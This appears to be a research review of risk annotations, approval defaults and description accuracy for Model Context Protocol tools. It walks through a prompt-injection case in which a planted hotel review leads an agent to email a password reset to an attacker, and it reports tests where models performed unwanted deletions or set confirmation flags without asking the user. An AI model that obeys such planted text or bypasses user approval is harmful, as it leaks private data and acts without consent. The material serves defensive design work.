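Providers can already avoid much of the problem by splitting a tool. The travel company could replace `manage_booking` with `view_booking`, `change_booking` and `cancel_booking`, each with accurate annotations. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy recommends this until SEP-1862 is available, and points out that a server that gives false annotations in its list of tools can give them just as easily in a `tools/resolve` response. Splitting a tool with three actions adds only a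 few definitions, which seems worthwhile for labels that work in every host today. A shell can't be split this way because it can run too many commands for each to have its own tool.

### When the session determines the risk

Even a label for one call with known arguments can be misleading, because the danger may come from other tools. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities:

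- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can easily create it by accident because they mix tools from different providers. MCP gives `search_emails` as an example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

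Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel booking in their email, check the hotel's website for its late-arrival policy, and tell a friend when to meet. The host offers `search_emails`, `read_page` and `send_message`, each from a different provider.

1. The model calls `search_emails` and finds the booking.
2. It calls `read_page` to open the hotel's website. An attacker has posted a guest review there, with an instruction to find the reader's latest password-reset email and send it to a certain address.
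3. The model follows the instruction and calls `search_emails` again.
4. It calls `send_message` and sends the email to the attacker.

Both email searches use the same tool with the same annotations, and only the search terms differ. The second is dangerous because the model has now read the attacker's instruction and has a way to send out what it finds.

A host could notice the combination if each tool had three labels:

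| Tool | Reads private data | Returns untrusted content | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | Yes | Yes, because anyone can email the user | No |
| `read_page` | No | Yes | Yes, inside the web address it requests |
| `send_message` | No | No | Yes |

The table also shows that two of the three tools can be enough to make the session dangerous. An attacker can put the instruction in an email, so `search_emails` and `send_message` are enough. `search_emails` and `read_page` are also enough, because the model can send the stolen text to the attacker's website by adding it to the address of a page it opens there. Both tools in this second pair could carry `readOnlyHint: true`, and a host that skips the dialog for read-only tools would then show the user nothing.

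MCP's current hints can't replace these labels. `openWorldHint` covers both receiving content from outside and sending data there, so a host can't use it to separate the last two columns. No hint covers private data. Vaughan (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a tool marked as read-only and closed-world could still read passwords from local files. Vaughan describes another proposal, SEP-1075, that would add the labels `reads_private_data` and `sees_untrusted_content`.

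With all three labels, a host could check every tool the user has switched on, or only those the model has called so far. Checking the switched-on tools gives an earlier warning, but many useful assistants would trigger the warning all the time. Checking the calls is more precise. Once private data and untrusted content have both entered the session, the host can block any call that could send data out, or require approval for it.

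A host should check for risky combinations of tools within a single provider as well as across providers. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories, and publish data from them in a pull request.

By 2026, large AI companies handled the trifecta differently. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outbound requests with fixed rules that an attacker can't bypass by manipulating a model. Anthropic relied on auto mode, in which Claude Code judges actions itself instead of asking the user. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested a harder attack, in which a software package contains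 instructions for the agent to fetch another package that secretly steals data. Labels wouldn't stop this attack, since fetching a package is an ordinary use of a shell.

### One level or several properties

A single level is easy to read and turn into policy. An administrator can require approval for everything at L4 or above without learning what each field means. Li and colleagues' formula also requires a single number to subtract. In its charter, the Interest Group for Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations leaves open the broader question of whether a few well-defined hints would be better than a richer vocabulary.

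The trouble is that tools at the same level can need different safeguards. L3 covers both looking up a passport number and saving a lasting change to a calendar. For the passport number, a host should control where the data goes next. For the calendar, it should show the change before making it. Separate properties can lead directly to the right response:

| Property | Useful response from the host |
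|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | Show the terms and ask first |
| Reads private data | Watch where the data goes next |
| Returns untrusted content | Be stricter about later calls |
| Sends data out | Show the recipient and the contents |
| Spends money | Check the amount against a budget |

Levels also fail to reveal the trifecta. `read_page` would probably be L1 because it only reads public pages, yet it can leak a password-reset email to an attacker. Any threshold that caught that call would also catch every other call that reads a web page.

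Declaring separate properties takes providers more work than declaring a single risk level, and many already leave MCP's four hints blank. But an organisation can calculate a level from properties, and the reverse isn't possible. gyorgy suggests reducing MCP's hints to three tiers for internal use, and MCPProxy's gateway similarly sorts calls into read, write and destructive. Even this small simplification can mislead, because gyorgy's middle tier, "mutating but recoverable", contains every non-destructive change. Under MCP's definitions, that would include a non-refundable `book_flight`. It is better to declare properties first and calculate levels from them, ideally keeping the properties as well.

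### Who should set the level

The provider knows the code, so it is best placed to declare what a call does. But the provider of `search_emails` doesn't know which other tools the user has installed, or whether the mailbox belongs to a student or a hospital. A provider also has a reason to declare a low risk level, since hosts interrupt users less often for tools that look safe.

The host must detect dangerous combinations because it can see the whole session. It could also grade tools without the provider's help, as Li and colleagues did, but it would then depend on the same vague descriptions. The models in Contract2Tool also often chose the wrong risk label.

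The organisation deploying the agent knows how serious a loss would be and who has permission to take actions that could cause one. This knowledge has to be kept up to date. Pan and Hou describe a needless escalation in which the system flagged a headquarters manager's question about stock across several brands because nobody had given the manager's new role the right permission. Organisations also know which servers they run. Model Context Protocol suggests letting annotations from a company's internal servers drive its policy and treating those from unknown servers as informational at best. Most hosts don't yet make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted.

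Dividing the job makes most sense. The travel company would declare that a particular call to `book_flight` spends €412 and is irreversible. A business could let its staff spend up to €500 without approval, while a private user would probably rely on the host developers' default. The host would apply that limit, but would still ask for approval of the €412 ticket if the model had just read a stranger's web page.

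## What agent applications do with the declarations

The travel company can declare that a call to `book_flight` spends €412 with no refund, but the traveller can approve or refuse the booking only if a program pauses the call to request approval. The host can request it before forwarding the call, and the server can request it through elicitation after the call arrives. Developers on each side often leave this step to the other, so many destructive calls run without anyone's approval.

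### Why neither side can count on the other

If the company's server prompts the traveller to confirm every purchase, the host has to display the prompt, and many hosts don't. The server can check whether a host supports these prompts, called elicitation, but not whether the host has already prompted the traveller itself. The tool's definition doesn't show the host whether the server will send a prompt.

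The outcome depends on both programs. If the host can't relay the question, it also depends on whether the server fails open, which means going ahead anyway, or fails closed, which means refusing:

| | Host relays the question | Host can't relay it, server fails open | Host can't relay it, server fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host asks before the call | The traveller answers twice | The traveller answers once | The server refuses a purchase that the traveller has just approved |
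| Host doesn't ask | The traveller answers once | The airline issues the ticket and nobody has asked | The server refuses the purchase |

MCP doesn't specify whether a server should fail open or closed, and developers have made different choices. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm if the host supports such requests, and otherwise deletes the database without asking. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

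By default, many agent applications neither ask the user before calling a tool nor pass on a server's question. These include the coding assistant Cline, the chat program LibreChat, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Any of these would run the database tool without asking anyone.

### How servers confirm destructive calls

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. For the servers, they sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry: the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and 800 chosen at random. They defined "destructive" more broadly than MCP does, including sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands, so `book_flight` would count as destructive.

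A program flagged 1,995 tools that looked destructive, and the researchers excluded 100 they had used to develop it. Two language models independently read the code of 366 of the remaining tools, and a third resolved disagreements. Of the 366, 269 turned out to be destructive. The program had missed most of the destructive tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and corrected their estimates accordingly.

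| What the server requires before a destructive call runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive annotation | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive annotation | 20% |
| A flag or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| The user's answer, unless the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| The user's answer in every case | 0.5% |

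An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% interval: 82% to 95%). The share with neither an annotation nor a confirmation is much less certain and could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. The models also labeled somewhat too many tools as destructive. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with almost all the labels for confirmation, but they judged five of the actions labeled destructive, such as renaming a project, to be reversible or harmless.

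A flag that the model can set is a weak safeguard. The travel company could add a `confirm` argument to `book_flight` and have the server refuse the purchase unless it is true. This requirement might make the model reconsider, but the model can still set the flag without consulting the traveller. In tests where the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set such a flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

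Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and 19 of those contain a total of 168 tools that by default ask the user before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of these tools go ahead anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 38 do not proceed. Most of the providers that wrote these questions have tools that can run without an answer.

### What hosts do by default

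Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of 1,723 MCP applications. They also looked for milder controls. In 77.2% of the applications, the user can switch servers or tools on and off in advance. The most common combination, in 40.0%, was a list of permitted tools and an activity log, with no approval step. In 20.0%, they found neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could call anything the application had connected to.

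Majeed and colleagues checked whether an application's code contains an approval step. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in fresh installations of 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 are applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to build their own agents.

| Default before an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
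| Ask the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decide from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Let a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven hosts that ask for approval include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, although VS Code makes exceptions for tools declared read-only and for servers in a sandbox. Only Codex CLI decides from annotations, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The 32 hosts with no approval step include Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI and n8n. AI coding agents did the tracing, and a second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts, whose approval behaviour matched the tracing.

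Setting `destructiveHint: true` changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, with Codex CLI and Qwen Code the only exceptions. Those 39 hosts either asked the user for approval regardless of the hint or didn't ask at all. In most of these programs, labeling a tool as destructive therefore gives the user no extra protection.

Running tools without approval by default is easier to justify in an SDK than in an application. An SDK's maintainers don't know whether it will be used for a chat program or for an overnight job with no user present, so they leave approval to the developer. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option that is off by default, and five others let the developer add a check before each call. But a developer who follows the shortest example in the documentation gets an agent that runs tools without asking for approval. Cline's *Permission Handling* warns that tools missing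 from the policy list are enabled and approved automatically, and says developers should set a policy for any tool that needs review.

Of the 32 hosts with no approval step, only 6 show a server's elicitation questions to the user by default. In the other 26, a server that proceeds when it cannot ask the user will run an ordinary destructive call without either the host or the server getting approval.

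### The two sides combined

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and determined whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. Among pairs with the 25 applications, the host prompts for approval in 31.9% and the server in 2.9%. In another 3.9%, the decision is left to Qwen Code's model. The call goes ahead with no enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs, or 74.9% when the SDKs are included.

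These percentages depend mostly on which applications the study included. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and the servers' own checks barely reduce that share. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. Each application also counts equally, however many people use it, so the percentages don't measure what share of real calls run unapproved. Users can also make the default settings stricter or looser.

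The missing approvals matter because models can be tricked into making these calls. The researchers tested prompt injection through four of the SDKs, and four of five low-cost models carried out an unwanted deletion in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth model never did.

### What different defaults would change

The researchers also calculated what would happen if everyone on one side changed their defaults. The table below shows the results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the search program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, so it roughly measures needless questions.

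| Change | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls that the server refuses | Flagged but harmless calls where somebody asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

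Universal support for elicitation would help little, because most destructive tools never send an elicitation request. Requiring every server to get an answer before proceeding would be safe but impractical while so few hosts relay the question. Across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse in 14.4% of pairs even though the user had already approved the call in the host. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare to servers that it obtains approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user. The server would then have to decide whether to trust the host's declaration.

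The third change has the largest effect and requires no new fields. A host would only have to follow MCP's existing rule that a tool without annotations may be destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their providers declare safe. Counting the tools that the search program missed would raise this to at least 10.6% across all hosts, and the share could rise further if providers learned that labeling a tool safe removes the dialog.

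The rule also has a gap even when every declaration is accurate. Under MCP's definitions, the travel company correctly labels `book_flight` as non-destructive, so a host following this rule would buy a non-refundable ticket without asking the user. Exempting only read-only tools from confirmation would close the gap but produce even more questions. Yao and colleagues mention this stricter version as a way to catch tools that wrongly declare `destructiveHint: false`.

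The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% probably understates the burden on users, because it covers only tools that the program flagged as looking destructive. A lookup tool with no annotations, such as `search_flights`, would also start to trigger a dialog on every call. Whether the third change is worthwhile depends on how carefully people still read the dialogs after seeing dozens of them in an afternoon.

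### Rules in the best-known applications

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, makes the most use of annotations. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if it is also declared read-only. This is sensible because a host can act on a warning without trusting the provider. Yao and colleagues found that Codex otherwise runs tools without asking if they are declared read-only, or both non-destructive and closed-world. It would therefore run `search_flights` immediately but ask before running `hold_seat` and `book_flight`, which the travel company declares open-world.

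Users can make Codex stricter. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an approval mode that lets tools declared read-only run and asks the user about all others, including those without annotations. It also describes a separate setting that blocks any of an app's tools that are declared destructive, without asking the user.

When an action requires approval, Codex asks the user by default, but it can now send the request to a second agent instead. According to OpenAI, this agent can review MCP calls that need approval because of their annotations. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. OpenAI has also removed an older policy that required approval for every command that changed something, even inside a sandbox. A session still configured to use that policy now stops with an error instead of silently switching to a looser one (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*).

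Microsoft is phasing out the read-only exemption in its editor VS Code. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* confirms that `readOnlyHint` affects whether the editor asks for approval before a call, and `openWorldHint` whether it asks the user to review the result, but only in sessions that use the older "Local" system for running agents. Microsoft will remove that system in February 2027. For sessions on its replacement, Microsoft tells providers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, and describes annotations as statements about behaviour, "not permission grants".

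The replacement relies on permission levels that the user chooses. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three. Under Manual, the default, the user must approve any action that their settings don't already approve. Under Assisted, a language model judges each call, and the user is asked only about those it doesn't approve. Allow all runs everything. Another mode, Autopilot, approves every tool and cancels any question a server sends through elicitation. This leaves no safeguard if the server continues after its question is cancelled, so Microsoft tells providers not to continue an action when the host cancels or declines the question.

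Anthropic's Claude Code has moved further from asking users for approval. In the current version, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it considers dangerous, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When a program starts a session with no user present, Claude Code by default denies any call that would need approval, unless the developer has arranged for it.

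Claude Code also lets providers mark a tool with `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` in its `_meta` field, an option that MCP's standard hints don't offer. In auto mode, Claude Code then asks the user directly, even if the user's own rules would have allowed the call. In the mode that never asks, it denies the call. The travel company could mark `book_flight` this way so that the user is asked every time, without depending on elicitation, but this would work only in hosts that recognise Anthropic's key.

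Google's Gemini CLI decides whether to ask for approval based on the server, ignoring the distinctions between tools. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, the CLI asks before MCP calls unless the user has marked the server as trusted, and servers are not trusted by default. The user can allow the call once, always allow that tool, or always allow the whole server. In sessions with no user to answer, the CLI treats a rule to ask as a refusal, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

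Fewer people now see those dialogs, because Gemini CLI stopped serving Google's individual and consumer plans on 18 June 2026. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs these users to its Antigravity products. One Antigravity user complained on Google's forum, in *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity*, that the extension asked for approval every time the agent used a harmless logging tool and ignored a setting meant to stop these requests.

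ChatGPT appears to follow MCP's cautious default when it sorts tools into reads and writes. Taylor, in *Quick Fix*, noticed that ChatGPT's developer mode listed all the tools of a server for the website dev.to as write tools, although they only fetched data. Adding `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` fixed the problem. The provider got a visible benefit from filling in the fields, but the case concerns only how ChatGPT labels tools, not when it asks before running them.

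| Application | Default for an MCP call with a user present | With nobody to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Asks, unless the annotations are reassuring enough | Refused every deletion in Yao and colleagues' test |
| VS Code with Copilot | Asks, unless settings or earlier approvals allow the call | Autopilot approves every tool |
| Claude Code | A second model reviews most actions | Denies calls that need approval |
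| Gemini CLI | Asks, unless the user trusts the server or has always allowed the tool | Refuses |

### Approval fatigue

A dialog protects users only if they read it. Most of the recent evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which published it to justify replacing dialogs with its own product, so it should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the requests, since most are for routine commands that deserve approval. But when Claude asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of the plans, so users evidently do refuse when a question seems worth their attention.

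Many users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The strongest evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

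The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding a real database would probably do better. The comparison with the classifier also covers only commands that were clearly dangerous from their text alone. A request to buy a ticket to Lisbon looks harmless, and whether it's a mistake depends on what the traveller wants. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

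Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people choose the mode themselves and may use manual approval for riskier work.

Given these results, the 5.4% in Yao and colleagues' calculation looks optimistic, because they counted whether someone has to approve a call, not whether that person reads the request. If every host asked for approval of every call not annotated as safe, users would see far more dialogs about harmless calls and would probably approve more of the harmful ones by habit. Some would turn the dialogs off. In Gemini CLI, a traveller who tires of confirming flight searches and clicks "always allow this server" also approves every future purchase on that server.

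Accurate declarations can therefore protect users indirectly. If a host can safely skip the approval dialog for `search_flights`, the traveller has more attention for the one about `book_flight`. Hosts could also make these dialogs more useful by showing the tool's annotations. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project knew of no host that did this, so users had to judge a call's risk from the tool's name and arguments.

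A provider knows which of its tools change things, so it can also let users turn those tools off. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that does this, and about 17% of its users had enabled it by March 2026. Someone who only wants an agent to summarise bug reports loses nothing in this mode, and never has to decide at the end of a long session whether to let the agent delete a branch. The mode would also have blocked the last step of the attack on GitHub's server that Willison described, in which the agent published private data in a pull request. A read-only mode can't help the traveller who wants a ticket, because that task needs a tool that spends money.

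## How complete and accurate published declarations are

A host can skip the approval dialog for `search_flights` only if the travel company has declared the tool read-only, and skipping it is safe for the traveller only if that declaration is true. In 2026, several research groups counted how many providers fill in the annotation fields on public MCP servers. Others compared tools' descriptions with their code. The counts are now quite good, but the evidence on accuracy mostly covers the prose descriptions, not the four annotation hints.

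### How many tools have annotations

The largest count covers remote servers. Providers run these on their own machines, and hosts connect to them over the network. Trofimov and Novikov, who compiled the catalogue of eight anomalies, took a snapshot of MCP's official registry on 27 July 2026 and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 remote servers in it. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. They recorded the hints on 98,291 tools but didn't call any, so the count covers what providers declare and not what the tools do.

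| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

One publisher, listed in the registry as pipeworx-io, supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. The first column therefore mostly reflects that publisher's template, and the second better shows what other providers do.

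Even a full set of hints may convey little. The most common combination in the census is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. Because the destructive and idempotent hints don't apply to read-only tools and open-world is the default, a host learns from these four fields only that the provider considers the tool read-only.

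The same rule explains the low figures for `destructiveHint`. Providers set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also declare read-only, where it doesn't apply. Where it does apply, the value is false about three-quarters of the time, meaning the provider declares the tool non-destructive.

About a quarter of the tools in the census have no hints, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive.

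### Why the samples differ

Many servers are packages that users download and run on their own machines, and the census left these out. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 of them at random from npm, a large public library of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords. Only 195 started. Together they offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

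Two smaller samples give very different figures. Afsar had earlier tested 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Shi, Fu and colleagues, who built SpellSmith, collected tools from 100 of the most-starred MCP servers on GitHub.

| Sample | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of npm packages | 2,766 | 58.8% |
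| Hand-picked servers | About 200 | 41.5% |
| Popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make the ecosystem look better annotated than it is, because they include many reference servers, whose developers set an example. But the GitHub sample, which consists of popular projects, has the lowest annotation rate in the table. Its age may be part of the reason, since the researchers probably collected it around February 2026, about half a year before Afsar's sample. Even so, choosing well-known servers can evidently bias the figure in either direction.

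Counting by tool also makes the figures less stable than the large totals suggest. In Afsar's sample, 194 servers offered at least one tool, of which 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Developers seem to decide once for a whole server, or to inherit the decision from a template, so the 2,766 tools reflect only 194 decisions. The largest server has 300 tools, so its developer could have moved the overall rate by almost 11 percentage points by deciding differently.

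This pattern helps hosts because if a server's first tool has no annotations, the others probably have none either, so the host's developer or the user can decide how to treat the whole server. A server with a few unlabelled tools among many labelled ones would be more confusing, but Afsar calculates that such servers are unlikely to exceed about 1.5% of those that start.

The samples also omit different servers. Afsar's sample covers only npm packages that run locally, which were about 31% of the registry in August 2026. Of the 400 packages, 150 never started, and another 53 needed a password or access key. The sample therefore provides no information about the annotations of servers that need a key, which often connect to private accounts where a wrong call could do real damage.

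Excluding the one large publisher, somewhere between two-fifths and four-fifths of the tools in these samples had no annotations, so no single percentage describes all of MCP.

### What descriptions leave out

When a tool has no annotations, the model and the user have to rely on its description. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers, gathered by August 2025. Programmers use "smell" to mean a sign of poor quality that isn't necessarily an error.

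The researchers drew up six criteria from Anthropic's documentation and other published advice. Three language models then scored each description from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Defect | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state the tool's limitations | 89.8% |
| Lacks guidance on when and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Doesn't explain the parameters | 84.3% |
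| Is too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Has poor examples or none | 77.9% |
| Doesn't make the purpose clear | 56% |

Limitations and guidance on when to use a tool matter most for safe use. The thirty-minute limit on `hold_seat` is a limitation, and the instruction to call `book_flight` only after the traveller has agreed to the price is guidance on when to use the tool. If the travel company's descriptions were typical, both would probably be missing.

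Only 2.9% of the descriptions had no defect, but a description can fail just for lacking examples, and Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples did not significantly reduce agents' success. The models' scores agreed well on five of the six criteria and moderately on examples, but this agreement doesn't establish that a score of 3 is the right cutoff.

None of the six criteria covers side effects or reversibility. A description of `book_flight` could explain the tool's purpose, parameters and limits well enough to pass all six without mentioning that the ticket is non-refundable. The study therefore supports the view that descriptions are thin, but it doesn't measure how often they omit the facts a cautious user would want. Shi, Fu and colleagues provide a little more evidence. About 65% of the descriptions in their sample gave only the tool's basic function, 28% added practical constraints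 such as input requirements, and the remaining 7% included security guidance.

Well-known providers don't seem to publish better declarations. Hasan and colleagues compared 23 servers from official organisations, such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft, with 80 from the community and found no significant difference on any criterion. With only 23 official servers, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

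A host can't rely on a model to fill in the gaps. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions, it could not reliably work out a tool's limitations from the existing text, so the researchers had to run the tools to find them. For example, a tool for historical share prices returned nothing when the start and end dates were the same.

The rewritten descriptions raised agents' success rate on a benchmark by a median of 5.85 percentage points. They also increased the median number of steps by 67% and made performance worse in about one case in six. Fuller descriptions may therefore make a provider's tools slower and more expensive to use, which would give even an honest provider a reason not to write them. The benchmark measured task completion, not whether the extra text prevented harm.

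### Checking descriptions against code

A complete description can still be false. Shi and colleagues, who gave the example of the weather tool that keeps a history of its users' cities, built a program called DCIChecker to find such mismatches. They define one as follows, where *F* is what a tool does for the caller and *E* is the set of effects it has on its surroundings:

```
mismatch if   F_claimed ≠ F_actual   or   E_actual ⊈ E_claimed
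```

A tool fails the first condition if it lacks a function its provider declares or has one its provider doesn't declare. It fails the second if it has an undeclared effect, but not if its provider warns of an effect that never happens.

DCIChecker checks a tool in four steps:

1. It collects the tool's name, schema and description, together with the code that handles a call. This includes helper functions up to three calls deep and a list of sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions.
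2. It sends all this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that asks whether the description is consistent with the code.
3. It sends the same material with a second prompt that asks whether the two are inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, it sends both explanations to the model again with a third prompt, which asks for an impartial decision.

The two prompts may look redundant, but the model's answer depends heavily on how the question is framed. Shi and colleagues tested each version on 400 real tools whose descriptions and code they had checked by hand:

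| Version | Flagged tools that really had a mismatch | Real mismatches that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Is it consistent?" | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Only "Is it inconsistent?" | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with an arbiter | 96.0% | 97.5% |

When asked only whether a tool was consistent, the model missed more than half of the mismatches. When asked only whether it was inconsistent, the model found them all but also flagged many tools that had none. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, and a third prompt settled those cases. Vetting a server with a single prompt will probably introduce a similar bias.

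### How many descriptions don't match

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 of them, or 9.93%. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description to check, so the rate among the remaining 17,030 was 11.20%.

Most users connect to whole servers, and 35.0% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the flagged tools, so a registry could remove much of the problem by contacting a fairly small number of developers.

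| Kind of mismatch | How it might look at the travel company | Share of flagged tools |
|---|---|---|
| The description promises something the code can't do | `search_flights` promises every airline but covers twelve | 35.4% |
| The code does something extra or different, or the description is too vague to tell | `search_flights` also looks for hotels | 39.8% |
| The code has an undeclared side effect | `search_flights` adds each search to a marketing profile | 24.8% |

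The 97.5% in the earlier table is the share of real mismatches that DCIChecker found in a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch and five of the cleared ones did, so DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 real mismatches.

But in the full collection, DCIChecker cleared far more tools than it flagged. If 2.5% of the 15,123 cleared tools also have a mismatch, it missed about 380. If 4% of the flagged tools are false alarms, about 76 were flagged wrongly. Roughly 2,200 tools would then have a real mismatch, about 13% of those with a description, and DCIChecker would have found around 83% of them. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases, but the published 9.93% is more likely to be too low than too high.

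DCIChecker's main weakness is vague descriptions. The researchers also planted mismatches in 280 tools, and DCIChecker found 263 of them. Of the 17 it missed, 14 had descriptions that were too broad, such as one that offers to process files without specifying how. It found 119 of the 120 undeclared side effects. The planted cases were probably clearer than many real ones, but the result is encouraging because side effects matter more to a cautious host.

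### A second count, by server

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar-looking figure, with substantial mismatches between documentation and code in about 13% of 10,240 servers. Its program, MCPDiFF, lists the functions in a server's code, uses a language model to summarise what they do, and calculates the share that the server's documentation covers.

| Functions that the documentation covers | Servers |
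|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to almost all | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

The last two rows make up the 13%. This figure and DCIChecker's 9.93% don't confirm each other, because the two programs measure different things:

| | DCIChecker | MCPDiFF |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tool | A whole server |
| Text it checks | The name, schema and description that the model reads | The project's README and manifest files |
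| Hidden functions | Count as a mismatch | Count as a mismatch |
| Promised functions that don't exist | Count as a mismatch | Don't count |
| Main result | 9.93% of tools | About 13% of servers |

DCIChecker's per-server figure is 35.0%, nearly three times MCPDiFF's. Much of the gap probably comes from their different thresholds. MCPDiFF counts a server as mostly matching if its documentation covers 19 of its 20 functions (95%), even if the missing one deletes an account. DCIChecker flags a server if even one tool fails, however trivial the failure.

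A README is mainly for people deciding whether to install a server, while the model reads the tool definitions, so a function missing from the README may still have an accurate description in the tool list. The function may also not be a tool, because MCPDiFF treats any function that no other function calls as an entry point.

Li and colleagues found that popular servers were less likely to have complete documentation. The share with full coverage fell from 53% among servers with under ten GitHub stars to 29% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. The share in the worst documentation category also fell, from 3.5% to 2.3%, and none of the 19 most popular servers was in it. This is probably because popular projects have more functions, which makes their developers less likely to document all of them or to neglect most of them.

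The paper gives no error rates for MCPDiFF. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the program from its published method and tested it on their own 197 confirmed mismatches. It found 90 of them. The comparison favours DCIChecker, because they had chosen the sample from DCIChecker's results and because MCPDiFF is designed to ignore functions that are described but don't exist.

### Which mismatches raise the risk

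A description that overstates what a tool does is often harmless. If `search_flights` covers only twelve airlines, the traveller may pay a little more than necessary, but the tool does nothing the traveller would object to. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Process some data" that only inserts two values into a fixed sentence, so an agent that calls it wastes a step.

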